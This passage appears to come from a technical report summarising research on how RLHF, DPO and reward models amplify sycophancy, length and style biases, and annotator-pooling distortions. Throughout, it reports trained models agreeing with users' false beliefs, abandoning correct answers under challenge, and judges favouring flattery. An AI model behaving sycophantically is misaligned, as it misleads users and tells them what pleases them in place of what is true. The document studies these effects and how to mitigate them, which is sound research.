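*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces sycophancy from labels to a reward and then to a policy. When a prompt contains a false belief, a response can either agree with the belief or correct it. Only labels that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two. If annotators pick the agreeing response in 62% of these comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives agreement a reward advantage of ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49.

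Optimization turns this advantage into a change in behaviour. With the shared objective, the odds of agreeing change by the factor

$$\frac{\text{odds after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where each *m* is the average of exp(*r*/β) over the reference model's responses of that kind. If every agreeing response scores 0.49 more than every correction, the factor is exp(0.49/β). A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would do so 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the figure at β = 0.1 would be 12%. A model that is sure of its facts is therefore partly protected.

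If corrections scored 0.49 more, the same optimization would nearly eliminate the agreement, so optimization amplifies whichever tendency the reward favours. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF when both fit the labels perfectly, so in theory a fixed dataset with this bias would produce the same behaviour without any rollouts.

Training may not increase agreement even when most labels favour it, because strong preferences count for more. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of the comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the falsehood is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log odds are slightly negative, so weak optimization would reduce it.

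Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers optimized against these scores with best-of-n sampling, increasing n raised sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing responses scored higher and lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts.

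A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned starting point, although the reward favoured corrections on most prompts. This is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in everything the PPO stage changed. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward of agreeing responses by just enough to keep agreement at its original level. In the example above, this penalty would be 0.49. They did not train a model with the penalty, and applying it requires a program that can reliably detect agreement.

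### Sycophancy from a dataset that doesn't show it

A fixed dataset can make a model sycophantic even if its labels don't visibly favour agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a message such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Later training on problems with checkable answers left the rate about the same.

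Most of the increase came from pairs made with Geng and colleagues' method, which always labels a larger model's response (here Qwen3-32B) as preferred over a smaller model's (Qwen3-0.6B). In the same test, the larger model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Training with the same texts and algorithm but every label reversed produced a rate of 0.6%, so the difference came entirely from the labels.

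Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This fits Pan, Cai and colleagues' formula, in which the best DPO policy follows the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two sources. DPO therefore pushes the policy towards whatever distinguishes the two models, including habits that never appear in the data.

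The size of the increase also depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast two kinds of response, including IPO and SimPO, produced at least as much as DPO.

The official version of Tülu 3 8B, whose pairs came from many models with GPT-4o as the judge, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled. They recommend drawing preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, which a large pool of models makes more likely. They tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They trained no reward model on these pairs, so their results don't show whether one would learn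 the same signal and pass it on through rollouts.

### Length and style

A small preference for length grows in the same way as a preference for agreement. If 55% of labels favour the longer of two answers, that answer has a reward advantage of 0.20. At β = 0.1, training would take a model from writing long answers half the time to writing them 88% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, in practice, RLHF greatly enlarges a slight length skew in the labels.

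Reward models can also exaggerate a bias before any policy training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of the Skywork preference data, when only one of two responses used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then rewrote responses so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, and compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

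On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the majority of annotators on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. They chose the flattering response about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, but three commercial models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who buys AI labels to save money may therefore get labels that favour flattery more than human labels would. Each comparison with people used only 100 pairs, and the researchers did not train policies to measure how much of the bias they would learn.

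### Whose preferences the labels record

Most datasets pool the choices of many annotators as if they came from one person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as a reward for a "mythical" user and show that optimizing for this user can leave real users worse off on average.

Suppose 60% of users prefer response A by 2 points of reward, and 40% prefer B by 6 points. B is better on average, by 1.2 points. But people with a 2-point preference already pick A 88% of the time, and people with a 6-point preference can pick B at most 100% of the time. A therefore wins 53% of the pooled labels. At β = 0.1, a policy that started out writing A and B equally often would end up writing A 76% of the time. The same 53% could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A, so collecting more labels of this kind would not reveal the problem.

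DPO and RLHF are equivalent under Gölz and colleagues' assumptions, which include a policy that can represent any distribution. The researchers measure a method's worst case by its distortion, which is the best average satisfaction any allowed policy could achieve divided by what the method achieves. For RLHF and DPO, distortion can grow exponentially as users' choices follow their preferences more consistently. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in head-to-head votes, keeps the growth linear. Linear growth is the best any method can guarantee when each user supplies only one label.

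Which responses are in the dataset also affects whose preferences prevail. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three responses, where raising the third one's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. This happens even with unlimited labels, because DPO in effect ranks a response by how often it beats the others in the dataset. In another example, some people like short summaries and others like long ones, and DPO leads to a medium length that neither group strongly favours.

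Recording who gave each label makes other approaches possible. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of 227 annotators and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. But the method may also give less weight to careful annotators with unusual tastes, because they can look careless. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement can reflect an ambiguous prompt or a real difference in values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore recommends publishing each annotator's choices. It notes that training on combined labels rewards a model equally for a decisive answer whether annotators agreed or were split.

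A dataset collected once also leaves out people who start using the model later and situations that nobody thought to include. In the OLMo 3 preference data, only 11 of about 260,000 examples contain a user correcting a fact, and none shows the model giving in to a false correction. How the model responds to false corrections therefore depends on what it generalizes from other conversations. Adding a reward model and rollouts doesn't fill this gap, because the reward model is trained on the same labels. Rollouts on new prompts can show how the model behaves, but someone still has to judge that behaviour.

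### Inspecting the data and correcting the reward model

An advantage of a fixed dataset is that developers can examine all of it before training. Tools that describe a dataset's preferences can reveal patterns such as the tendency to disfavour refusals in LMArena's data, and the CHES score can identify pairs likely to cause displacement.

The OLMo case shows how inspection can fail. Blank and colleagues had an AI judge rate how far each response agreed with the user. It found agreement in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. On this evidence, the dataset should have made the model less sycophantic. They also removed the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method linked most closely to sycophancy, but the trained model was no less sycophantic. In earlier work, the same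 method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

The signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. Discarding 70% of the pairs at random, which left about 75,000, did not reduce the effect. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports a similar difficulty with supervised fine-tuning, where removing examples of unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly poorly.

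A developer who trains a reward model on the labels can test it before using it to train the policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed how to correct a reward model's biases. They took response pairs without a given bias, added the bias to the rejected response and continued training on the altered pairs. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its RewardBench scores barely changed. However, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting, because the method overcorrected biases that had matched people's own.

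*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that when a developer corrects one bias, optimization can exploit another instead. It also cites work in which two corrections for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

A developer can reuse a corrected reward model to train later policies, which spreads the cost of the correction over several projects, but any remaining errors also carry over to those policies. Developers can also only test for biases they think of. The unchanged RewardBench scores show that a general benchmark can miss even a large change in how a reward model treats jargon or vagueness.

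With either method, the developer still has to test what the finished policy writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports three attempts to train models to refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one attempt, the policy ranked the training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. That test was too small to rule out occasional refusals, since a model that refuses 17% of the time would refuse none of 16 requests in about one test in 20. With 1,000 requests, zero refusals would rule out any refusal rate above 0.3% at 95% confidence, and generating the responses would cost less than 10 cents at the prices assumed in the worked bill.
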